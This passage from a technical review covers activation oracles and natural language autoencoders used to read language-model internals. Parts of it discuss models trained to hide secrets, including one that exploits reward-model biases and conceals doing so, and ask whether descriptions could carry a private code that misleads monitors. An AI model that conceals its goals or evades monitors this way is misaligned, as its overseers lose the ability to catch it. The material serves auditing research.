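| A country's currency | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| An athlete's position | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Average of all six relations | 38% | 32% | 70% |

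The comparison with Patchscopes shows how much training helps. The comparison with probes is weaker, because Pan and colleagues took the probe scores from the Patchscopes experiments, which used older models. The Paris problem also remains, because a decoder that detects Japan in an activation can answer "the yen" from facts it learned in training. Pan and colleagues credit the decoder's "language prior" for its success on new questions.

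Pan and colleagues also used the decoder to change the target's behaviour. Given a question and a desired answer, they worked out which changes to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give that answer, then adjusted the target's weights to produce those changes. When they used this method to make Llama 3 act as if it loved the Golden Gate Bridge, it advised a user with ten dollars to spend the money at the bridge's toll plaza. They regard this as evidence that the decoder is not just hallucinating, since an adjustment based on a misreading would be unlikely to produce the intended behaviour.

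They also note that three kinds of instruction may not be varied enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise lists generalisation among LatentQA's unsolved problems.

### How an activation oracle takes in a vector

Karvonen and colleagues kept the basic method of LatentQA and broadened the training data, hoping one reader model could answer almost any question. In a post on the work, Anthropic describes the aim as probes "on demand". A researcher would write down the property of interest instead of collecting examples and training a new classifier for it.

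In an AO's prompt, each activation gets its own placeholder, a question mark. A prompt with three activations from layer 18 reads "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle is again a copy of the target model. It processes the prompt normally through its second layer, and then software adds one activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and h′ is the vector that continues through the oracle. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h.

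For example, let h = (3, 4) and v = (80, −60). Their lengths are 5 and 100. The direction of v is (0.8, −0.6), which becomes (4, −3) at length 5, so

h′ = (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1)

If v were (800, −600), the result would be the same. The formula therefore works without adjustment for activations from different layers, even though their lengths can differ greatly. It also works for the difference between two models' activations, or for the direction of an SAE feature. However, it removes the activation's length, so the oracle can't use that information.

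The LatentQA decoder instead replaced the placeholder's vector with the activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the vectors at the placeholders grew during training to about 20 times their usual length when the activation was inserted after the first layer, and 100,000 times when it was inserted after the second. Adding a vector of matched length fixed this. With Llama 3.3 70B, adding after the second layer also gave results 1% to 11% better than adding after the first, though for two smaller models the choice of layer made no difference to the training loss.

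### A million training examples

The oracles learn from three kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby tokens | 600,000 | Write the text just before or just after the activations |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Answer questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions about the target's instructions, from the LatentQA dataset |

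The classification questions come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 examples each, on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether one sentence follows from another. People had already labelled the texts, so Karvonen and colleagues only had to rewrite the labels as questions and answers. Predicting nearby tokens needs no labels because the correct answer is already in the text. Half of the text for this task comes from web pages and half from chat logs.

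In two-thirds of the classification examples, the oracle receives an activation from a single token. Karvonen and colleagues preferred single tokens because an oracle with activations from a whole review could reconstruct the review and classify its sentiment from the reconstructed text. They chose the token at random from the last few after finding that oracles trained on a fixed position generalised poorly.

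Nearby-token prediction makes up 60% of the examples and directly rewards the oracle for recovering text. Predicting the text after an activation can be a useful task because it may require information about what the target model was going to write. But the oracle is also a language model, so if it can infer the preceding words, it can often predict the following ones without that information.

Each activation comes from a layer 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the target. Training takes about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. It needs little compute partly because it adjusts only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights in each layer, and leaves the oracle's other weights fixed.

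The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was set up and trained differently. It replaced placeholder vectors instead of adding to them, read only one middle layer, predicted only earlier text, and had all its weights trained. Any difference between its results and those of the open models could therefore come from these choices as well as from the model.

### Variety and quantity

To find out which data mattered, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles first on the system-prompt questions alone, then with classification added, and finally with nearby-token prediction as well. The full mixture scored highest in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Some tests, such as getting a secret word out of a fine-tuned model, were quite unlike the training data.

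This doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity, because each new kind of data also made the training set larger. The researchers therefore ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B.

| Training set | Questions with labelled answers | Nearby-token examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without nearby tokens | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Reduced full mixture | 160,000 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| Full mixture | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

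The reduced mixture was the same size as the set without nearby tokens and had far fewer questions, but it did better on most measures. The full mixture did best overall. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that variety and quantity both help.

The evidence for quantity is straightforward, since the full and reduced mixtures have the same proportions. The evidence for variety is harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include an oracle trained on 400,000 examples of nearby-token prediction alone. Nearby-token prediction might be a better task than the other two, in which case that oracle would do as well as one trained on the mixture.

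More varied training data also seems to make results less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step). When Gemma 2 9B's oracle was trained only on system-prompt questions, it scored 91% at identifying a user's gender with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. With the full mixture, results were fairly stable at every learning rate except the highest. But more data didn't help on a test of facts about fictional people, where the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracles scored about the same whichever mixture they were trained on.

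### Answers that a researcher can trace

An AO's answer doesn't show what in the activation led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an encoder that turns the activation into a short list of active concepts. The model that answers, called the decoder, receives only that list and the question, so a researcher who doubts an answer can check the list.

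The encoder resembles an SAE. For an activation a from Llama 3.1 8B, it calculates a score for each of 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the result back into a vector for the decoder:

a′ = W<sub>emb</sub> · TopK(W<sub>enc</sub>a + b)

Suppose there were only five concepts, with scores of 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.8 and 0.1, and the encoder kept the two highest. The decoder would receive 3.1e<sub>2</sub> + 1.8e<sub>4</sub>, where e<sub>2</sub> and e<sub>4</sub> are the learned vectors for the second and fourth concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for questions in general.

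Huang, Choi and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, cut into pieces of 48 tokens. The target model processes the first 32 tokens. The encoder takes the activations from the last 16 of those, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens from the concepts. In a training run of 72 million tokens without a correction, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing for any token. An extra loss term that nudges unused concepts towards activations they almost match kept over 90% in use.

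The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as marital status. They kept only dialogues in which the target's answers to several questions were consistent with the same assumption. These labels depend on how the target behaved, so they should reflect its internal state better than LatentQA's labels, which come from the instructions. On gender and age, which were held out of training, the decoder eventually matched a LatentQA decoder that could read the full activations.

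In one case study, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. One concept, whose automatically written description mentions "legal or formal contexts", was active for 48 of the 50 requests. This somewhat supports the decoder's answer, since the description came from a separate process. But the description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might well be active on harmless requests too. The question also invited an answer about self-interest.

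The evidence is better for a well-known arithmetic mistake, in which Llama judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, which is independent evidence that the concept affects the answer.

Tracing an answer also requires interpreting the concepts. For one male user, the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person can work out the connection, but has to infer it from the descriptions, as with SAE features.

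The narrow channel can also lose information. Huang, Choi and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. With a jailbreak that hid the request in a story about a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action half the time, while LatentQA and direct questioning of the target each did so less than 30% of the time. With another jailbreak, removing the channel more than tripled the decoder's success rate. But without the channel there is no list of concepts, so the researcher can no longer trace the answer.

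More training data helped the decoder make better use of the channel, but the concepts stopped becoming more interpretable at around 100 million tokens. By then, ordinary SAEs that kept 50 active features had overtaken them in interpretability. In preliminary tests, keeping more concepts did not solve the problem.

### Better questions for oracles

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al.) attributes part of the vagueness of AO answers to the LatentQA questions. These often ask about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain those details. An oracle that has to answer anyway can lower its loss by guessing, or by giving a general answer that fits many prompts. The questions also concern what someone told the target to do, while researchers usually want to know about the target's own reasoning.

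Their replacement questions come from a target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the whole chain, splits it into two parts and writes a question about the second. The oracle receives activations only from the first part. Suppose a model solving a counting problem counts one case twice and later points out the mistake. Sonnet might split the chain just before the model points it out and ask what error the model will find. Sonnet is told to write questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations.

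This is a sensible way to get questions about reasoning that the model has not yet written down. But Sonnet has no access to the activations, so it can only guess which questions can be answered from them, much as Claude's summaries in the warm start for NLAs are guesses. The target also chooses its words partly at random, so at the split it may not yet have represented the error it later finds. A question about the error would then reward guessing, as a LatentQA question can.

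Bauer and colleagues made three other changes. For nearby-token prediction, they replaced web text with the target's own chains of thought. They gave the oracle the activations from layers 21 to 25 together, after finding that layer 22 of Qwen3-8B worked best on its own. They also doubled the injection strength, which in the earlier example would give (3, 4) + (8, −6) = (11, −2).

AObench was built to measure the effects. Its eleven tests include finding a secret word, predicting the numbers in a calculation, and telling whether a model is about to change its line of reasoning. Scores are adjusted for chance.

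| Change | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions in place of LatentQA, alone | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| The target's own text in place of web text, alone | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | About +0.025 |
| Layers 21 to 25 together | About +0.05 |
| Doubled injection strength | A small gain |
| All the changes together | 0.244 to 0.435 |

The new questions accounted for about a third of the total gain, more than any other change. The score for how specific the answers were also rose, from 0.076 to 0.205, but it is still low. Bauer and colleagues describe the overall improvement as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use.

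Some of the improvement may come from training on material similar to the tests, since the new training data consist largely of chains of thought and several AObench tests use activations from a model in the middle of reasoning. The first two changes both introduce text that the target generated, so their separate effects don't simply add up. A language model scores the open-ended answers, and Bauer and colleagues found this scoring to be noisy.

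The way a test is scored can affect an oracle's results as much as its training does. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activation contains. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But its AUC, based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", was 0.83, so it had detected the difference between the two kinds of case but its threshold for answering "Yes" was in the wrong place.

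The number of activations also matters. When asked why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50 tokens' activations. AObench therefore supplies at least 20 activations by default. However, a longer run of activations also makes the surrounding text easier to reconstruct, which is why Karvonen and colleagues favoured single tokens in classification.

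Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve the finished oracle with further training. Training on narrow tasks let it match linear probes but never clearly beat them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge, rewarding answers that were specific, relevant and not obviously wrong. This raised some test scores and lowered others. The main problem was that the judge couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with detailed instructions. An NLA avoids this problem because its reward comes from the reconstruction error. Bauer and colleagues expect that NLAs will eventually provide a better starting point for oracles than nearby-token prediction does.

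## What the two training objectives reward, in theory

Training rewards an NLA for descriptions that the AR can use to rebuild the activation, and an oracle for answers that match the ones researchers supply. A reader model could do very well at either task and still write false things about the target model.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises it by making a claim about what it does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two quoted words may be all the AR needs. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, for instance that the model is estimating the reader's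 social class, changes the error only as far as the new words change the AR's output, so a false claim that leaves the output unchanged scores as well as the true one.

Their other example comes from earlier Anthropic research. When Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". An AR that recovered only what the phrases have in common would score them equally, though only the first shows a reader how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that a real AR would respond somewhat differently to the two phrases, but the difference would not depend on which one explains more.

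Experiments give some support to this argument. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, trained a system much like an NLA on Qwen3-8B and tested whether its descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. The system wrote a description of each of 1,000 activations and turned it back into a vector. In 95.7% of cases, the original activation was the closest of the 1,000 to that vector. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so a description of up to 128 tokens can identify its activation and still contain many invented details. For example, in a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description at the token "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev thinks the retrieval result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

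The descriptions could also omit what a researcher would most want to know. When Qwen3-8B read expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. A linear probe on the same activations always found the first digit of the answer on problems of medium difficulty. The activations therefore contained at least part of the answer, but the system had learned to do well without reporting it.

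The NLA that started from false summaries is stronger evidence, because almost everything it wrote was wrong, yet it still reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary NLA. One of the false summaries shows how this is possible. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages and that the final word, "wheat", ended a digression about Japanese pottery. A reader could still work out that the passage concerned a traditional craft and ended in "wheat". *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also cites an earlier finding that removing a description's final paragraph, which is about the last token, badly damaged the AR's reconstruction, while removing both of the other paragraphs had hardly any effect. If this holds generally, a high FVE is weakest as evidence for the accuracy of those other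 two paragraphs, which are the ones auditors most want to read.

Reconstruction does depend somewhat on whether a description's claims are true, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the source text from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, it grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and more when they deleted a false claim related to the text than an unrelated false one. They conclude that the AR can be used as a weak check on individual claims.

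Šekrst and Geld think the AR responds to closeness instead. A false claim about a king from the right dynasty moves the AR's output nearer to the correct vector than a claim about baking would, and true claims do best because they are usually the closest. Both readings fit the deletion results. But if training penalised false claims, they should become rarer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The deletion test covered only claims about the source text, so it gives no direct evidence about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

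Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an AV may report honestly even when the target model would lie if asked, because training rewards the AV for conveying as much of the activation as it can. Šekrst and Geld reply that an encoding could identify the activation perfectly and still be wrong about what the activation does. The reward gives the AV a reason to mention a deceptive plan that makes up a large part of the activation, but much less reason to call the plan deceptive if other words would lead the AR to the same vector.

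Šekrst and Geld propose a test for such claims. A researcher edits the claim and checks whether the AR's output changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the target model with the difference between the two outputs and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. A successful test shows that the activation affects the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the activation is, for example, a belief rather than a representation of the instructions.

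### Could the words be a private code?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly. Let σ be a relabelling that replaces every possible text z with another text σ(z), never using the same replacement twice. Suppose the AV writes σ(z) wherever it used to write z, and the AR reverses the replacement before reading:

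AR(σ<sup>−1</sup>(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The AR's output doesn't change, so the FVE doesn't either. If σ swaps "the user is sincere" and "the user is lying", a human reader will get every such case backwards, and the FVE will not show it.

The proof covers only the reconstruction score, not the rest of NLA training. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the AV's descriptions close to ordinary English, so training is unlikely to produce a wholesale relabelling. Denamganaï also notes that FVE and readability could still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces.

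Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography, a hidden code in the descriptions, by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the AR. Paraphrasing them, shuffling the bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Translation would break a code that relied on exact words or their order, so this is good evidence against one.

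Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the descriptions coherent, and the other shortened them to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably point out that both rewrites remove information, so the drop isn't evidence of a code. But the first result does suggest that contradictory claims help the AR, although some of them must be false.

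Denamganaï tried a different check, giving the descriptions to an AR from another NLA. This outside AR was not trained on any conventions that the AV and its own AR had developed together. With the NLA of Qwen2.5-7B, the outside AR was as good as the original at helping to pick out true accounts of a conversation, but with the NLA of Gemma 3 12B, the original AR did better on accounts in their original wording. This suggests that the Gemma AV and AR had developed some conventions of their own.

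The AR seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, but the tests don't show that the descriptions are true. A false description such as "Sarah gives away marbles" keeps its meaning when translated into French just as well as a correct one would.

### Telling a true account from a similar false one

In Denamganaï's terms, training an NLA is a generative game, in which the AR produces one vector and never compares rival accounts of it. Oversight is a discriminative game, in which a reader uses the description to decide which of several accounts is true. A description that works well in training can fail in oversight if the accounts differ in details that the AR doesn't need to produce the vector.

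To test this, Denamganaï took 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation. It then made two sets of false rivals for each account, one with a single claim altered and one with two, and up to eight rivals in each set. Various monitors (models or scoring methods that rank the accounts) then received the NLA's description. The true account might stand out for reasons unrelated to the description, so Denamganaï also gave each monitor a description from the wrong conversation, to find the floor. The reported gain is

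gain = (AUC − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, an AUC of 0.615 with a floor of 0.56 gives a gain of 0.055/0.44, or about 12%.

Monitors for Qwen reached gains of 58% to 74% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. When the alternatives were edited versions of the true account, a language model gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma from reading the descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% from reading the transcript. So the descriptions usually identified the conversation but left out most of the details that separated true accounts from false ones.

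Part of the loss may occur before the AV writes anything. Monitors that used the activation directly also gained no more than about 30%, and each activation came from a single token near the end of the conversation. The problem also affects activation oracles. When an oracle's answer replaced the description, the gain for Gemma was 19%, although the oracle received only the request "Describe this text." and might have done better with specific questions.

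The transcript was bound to do at least as well as the descriptions in terms of available information. The target model computes the activation from the transcript, and the AV writes the description from the activation. Neither step can add information about what the transcript says. A description can add information only about the target model itself, such as a disposition that fine-tuning put into its weights.

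### A blind spot in the reconstruction loss

A description can also contain real information about an activation and earn nothing for it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, derive this from the loss. Suppose the AV has written a description z, which fits several possible activations H. Let μ be their average, weighted by how likely each one is given z. Activations have length 1, and so does the AR's guess u, so

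E‖H − u‖² = E‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2u·E[H] = 2 − 2u·μ

The AR does best by pointing u in the same direction as μ, which makes u·μ equal to the length of μ. The lowest loss that any AR can achieve is therefore

2 − 2‖μ‖

Adding information to a description lowers the best possible loss only if the average of the activations that still fit the description becomes a longer vector.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The table adds "right or up" to their example for comparison.

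| Description | Remaining activations | Average μ | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, so they are equally informative. But left and right average to zero, so "horizontal" scores no better than an empty description. If the AR could guess vectors of any length, the lowest loss would be 1 − ‖μ‖², and "horizontal" would still score no better than an empty description.

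Something similar might happen with a description of a real activation that said the model had formed a strong opinion of the user, but not whether the opinion was good or bad. An auditor would like to know that, but the AR could do little with it if the two opinions correspond to roughly opposite directions. Exact cancellation must be rare in vectors with thousands of dimensions, so the reward for such information would more often be small than zero.

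Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation remains. The reconstructor has to separate the noise from the activation, and the description helps by ruling out possibilities that the noisy copy leaves open.

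In the example, suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noise has b/a = 0.6, and the noisy copy divided by a is (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, right and up are almost equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.008.

Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

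R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, where λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 to 8

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. The range of noise levels matters because with hardly any noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation from the noisy copy regardless of the description, and with only noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, or one bit, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

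Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with both rewards for three target models and had a language model check the descriptions against the source text.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
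| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as ordinary ones for answering questions about the source text, recognising its continuation and predicting whether the model would refuse. For each model, the average scores of the two kinds of description on these tests differed by little more than a point.

The improvement is encouraging, but most of the claims in the descriptions are still unsupported, and the derivation doesn't predict the improvement. Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information about the activation but still has no term for truth, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs in other ways, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

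### Why useful content can decline

The same mismatch appears over the course of training. Bazzani and Mossing saw scores fall on two tests, naming a method for a maths problem and dating a book excerpt, while reconstruction improved. The decline appears in averages over 12 training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. An auditor would like to read a phrase such as "using Vieta's formula", but it may do little to help the AR reconstruct the activation.

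A poor score can have other causes. The activations may lack the information, as they perhaps do for a blogger's age or the influence of a misleading hint. The NLA may also not have trained for long enough to recover secret words or notice injected concepts, since its scores on both kept rising for most of training. Longer training would help if the NLA is undertrained, make no difference if the information is absent, and lower the scores if the reward favours other content.

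Bazzani and Mossing partly corrected the reward by adding 50 iterations in which a language model judge rewarded true claims about the source text and penalised false ones. The claims became considerably more accurate, but the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. The judge also can't reward true claims about the target model's reasoning, because it can only check claims that the source text confirms or contradicts.

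### What training on known answers rewards

Oracles learn only from cases where researchers already know the answer, such as which persona they asked a model to adopt or whether a review is positive. Researchers don't have activations reliably labelled for whether a production model is hiding a goal. A low training loss therefore doesn't directly guarantee that an oracle will answer that question correctly. Its accuracy depends on how well it generalises.

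Oracles sometimes generalise surprisingly well. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a target model, although they had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. The paper attributes many of the apparent successes to text inversion, which it traces to the training on nearby tokens. The two findings are compatible, since an oracle can generalise well to one kind of question and badly to another.

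Even within the training data, the loss rewards guessing. It is lowest when the oracle gives each answer a the probability

P(a | activation, question)

If the activation has no bearing on the question, the oracle minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the training examples for that question. Suppose four answers are equally common. An oracle that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −log 0.25, or about 1.4. If it instead puts 90% of its probability on "I can't tell" and divides the rest equally, each real answer gets 0.025 and the loss rises to about 3.7. Unless the training data include examples where "I can't tell" is correct, putting any probability on that answer raises the loss. This is why *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends questions that the activations can plausibly answer.

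The same formula suggests that an oracle guessing among several answers should give different ones when asked repeatedly, so inconsistent answers can reveal a guess. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept only the cases where at least 80% agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This check misses guesses that are always the same, such as the Qwen oracles' habitual "No".

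An oracle can also base a wrong answer on the content of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks. The oracle gave an explanation about brand names, saying that users chose "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. An NLA also invents things, but it has no question to base them on. Its training penalises it little for omitting a topic that doesn't help the AR, whereas an oracle's training penalises it whenever it fails to give the expected answer.

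## Experiments with models trained to hide something

In an auditing game, an auditor tries to identify a trait that researchers have hidden in a model organism. The auditor can be a person or another language model, and the researchers score the attempt against the answer they know. Karvonen and colleagues credit the idea to Marks and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a model to pursue a hidden objective.

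The score doesn't depend on either reader model's training objective. But an auditor can also uncover many secrets just by talking to the target, so there is little reason to use a reader model unless it does better than conversation alone.

### A word, a gender and an instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds of secret-keeping model.

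| Secret | Target model | What the target learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Gemma 2 9B | Give hints about the word without saying it |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Give advice that suits a woman (or a man), while denying any knowledge of the user's gender |
| An instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Follow an instruction written in Base64, such as "reply in Polish", without revealing it |

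Base64 is a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The other two secrets never appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model has to infer them from the replies it learns to give. The researchers checked that it had done so, for example by letting the word-guessing models give hints about any word. The models chose the secret word about as reliably as an ordinary Gemma that had the word in its prompt.

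Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on these models. They sent the target a demand such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the target gave a harmless reply. They then gave the oracle the activations from the whole prompt and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses the model's internals). On hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. It identified the user's gender correctly 97% of the time, again better than the earlier white-box methods. Those methods also took more work, with up to four steps that Cywiński and colleagues had tuned by hand for each task.

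Black-box methods, which use only text, were harder to beat. The most successful was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and the target completes it. In a variant, the target completes the user's message instead. These methods succeeded over 90% of the time on gender and hidden instructions but were much weaker on secret words. The oracle matched or beat them on secret words and gender but was far behind on hidden instructions.

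Even the 59% might not come from reading what the target had worked out. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor too weak to decode Base64, but the oracle is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which could decode some of it before the secret-keeping training. The oracle could therefore have recovered the encoded text from the activations by text inversion and then decoded it itself.

This objection doesn't apply to the secret word, but 21% is a low score. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so its activations may not contain it. But a model that is giving a hint has to use the word. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained similar versions of Qwen3-8B, and an ordinary oracle named the word 93% of the time when it read activations from a hint. The oracle also did well when the target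 was writing uninformative text, so it wasn't only solving the hints. The two results come from different models with different training, but they suggest that an auditor should get the target to use its secret instead of asking for it.

The results also depend on which activations the oracle reads. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% on the secret word when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. For the other secrets, the whole prompt usually worked better. Activations from halfway through the target model's layers also worked better than those from three-quarters of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a real auditor would find it hard to tune the choice of tokens because they would have no answers to check against.

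### A hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a more complicated secret, the reason for a model's behaviour. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in the same way as the model in the original auditing game.

Reward models score a language model's replies during reinforcement learning. The target model's pretraining data included synthetic documents about a fictional paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that lists 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to replies that advise seeing a doctor. Later training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

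The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the target, read NLA descriptions, read SAE features and search the training data. It then wrote a report on the root cause and any odd behaviours, or quirks, it had found. A report counted as a success only if it established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just listing quirks. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

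| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The auditor could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable gain |
| All stages | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining only | No benefit, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost at once | No reliable gain |

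In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe. It then read the NLA's descriptions across the reply and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

The NLA's training data didn't include the Oxford documents, but the NLA started from the target's weights, which already contained what the target had learned from those documents. As with France and Paris in Patchscopes, the activation may have held only the chocolate, and the AV may have supplied the rest from what was already in its weights. The result is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it is much weaker evidence of what that activation contained. The comparison with SAEs is also uneven, since an SAE doesn't start with a language model's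 knowledge.

NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the auditor found. They mainly helped it connect a quirk it had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias.

Success also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on a layer just before the target's midpoint, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The team used that two-thirds depth in its main evaluations of Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An auditor who didn't know about the earlier finding could easily have picked a layer where the NLA's descriptions leave out the root cause.

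### Reading the difference between two models

Sometimes an auditor has both the suspect model and the original that it came from. The auditor can then run both on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

δ(t) = h<sub>suspect</sub>(t) − h<sub>original</sub>(t)

Anything the two activations share cancels out, so δ should mostly contain what the extra training changed.

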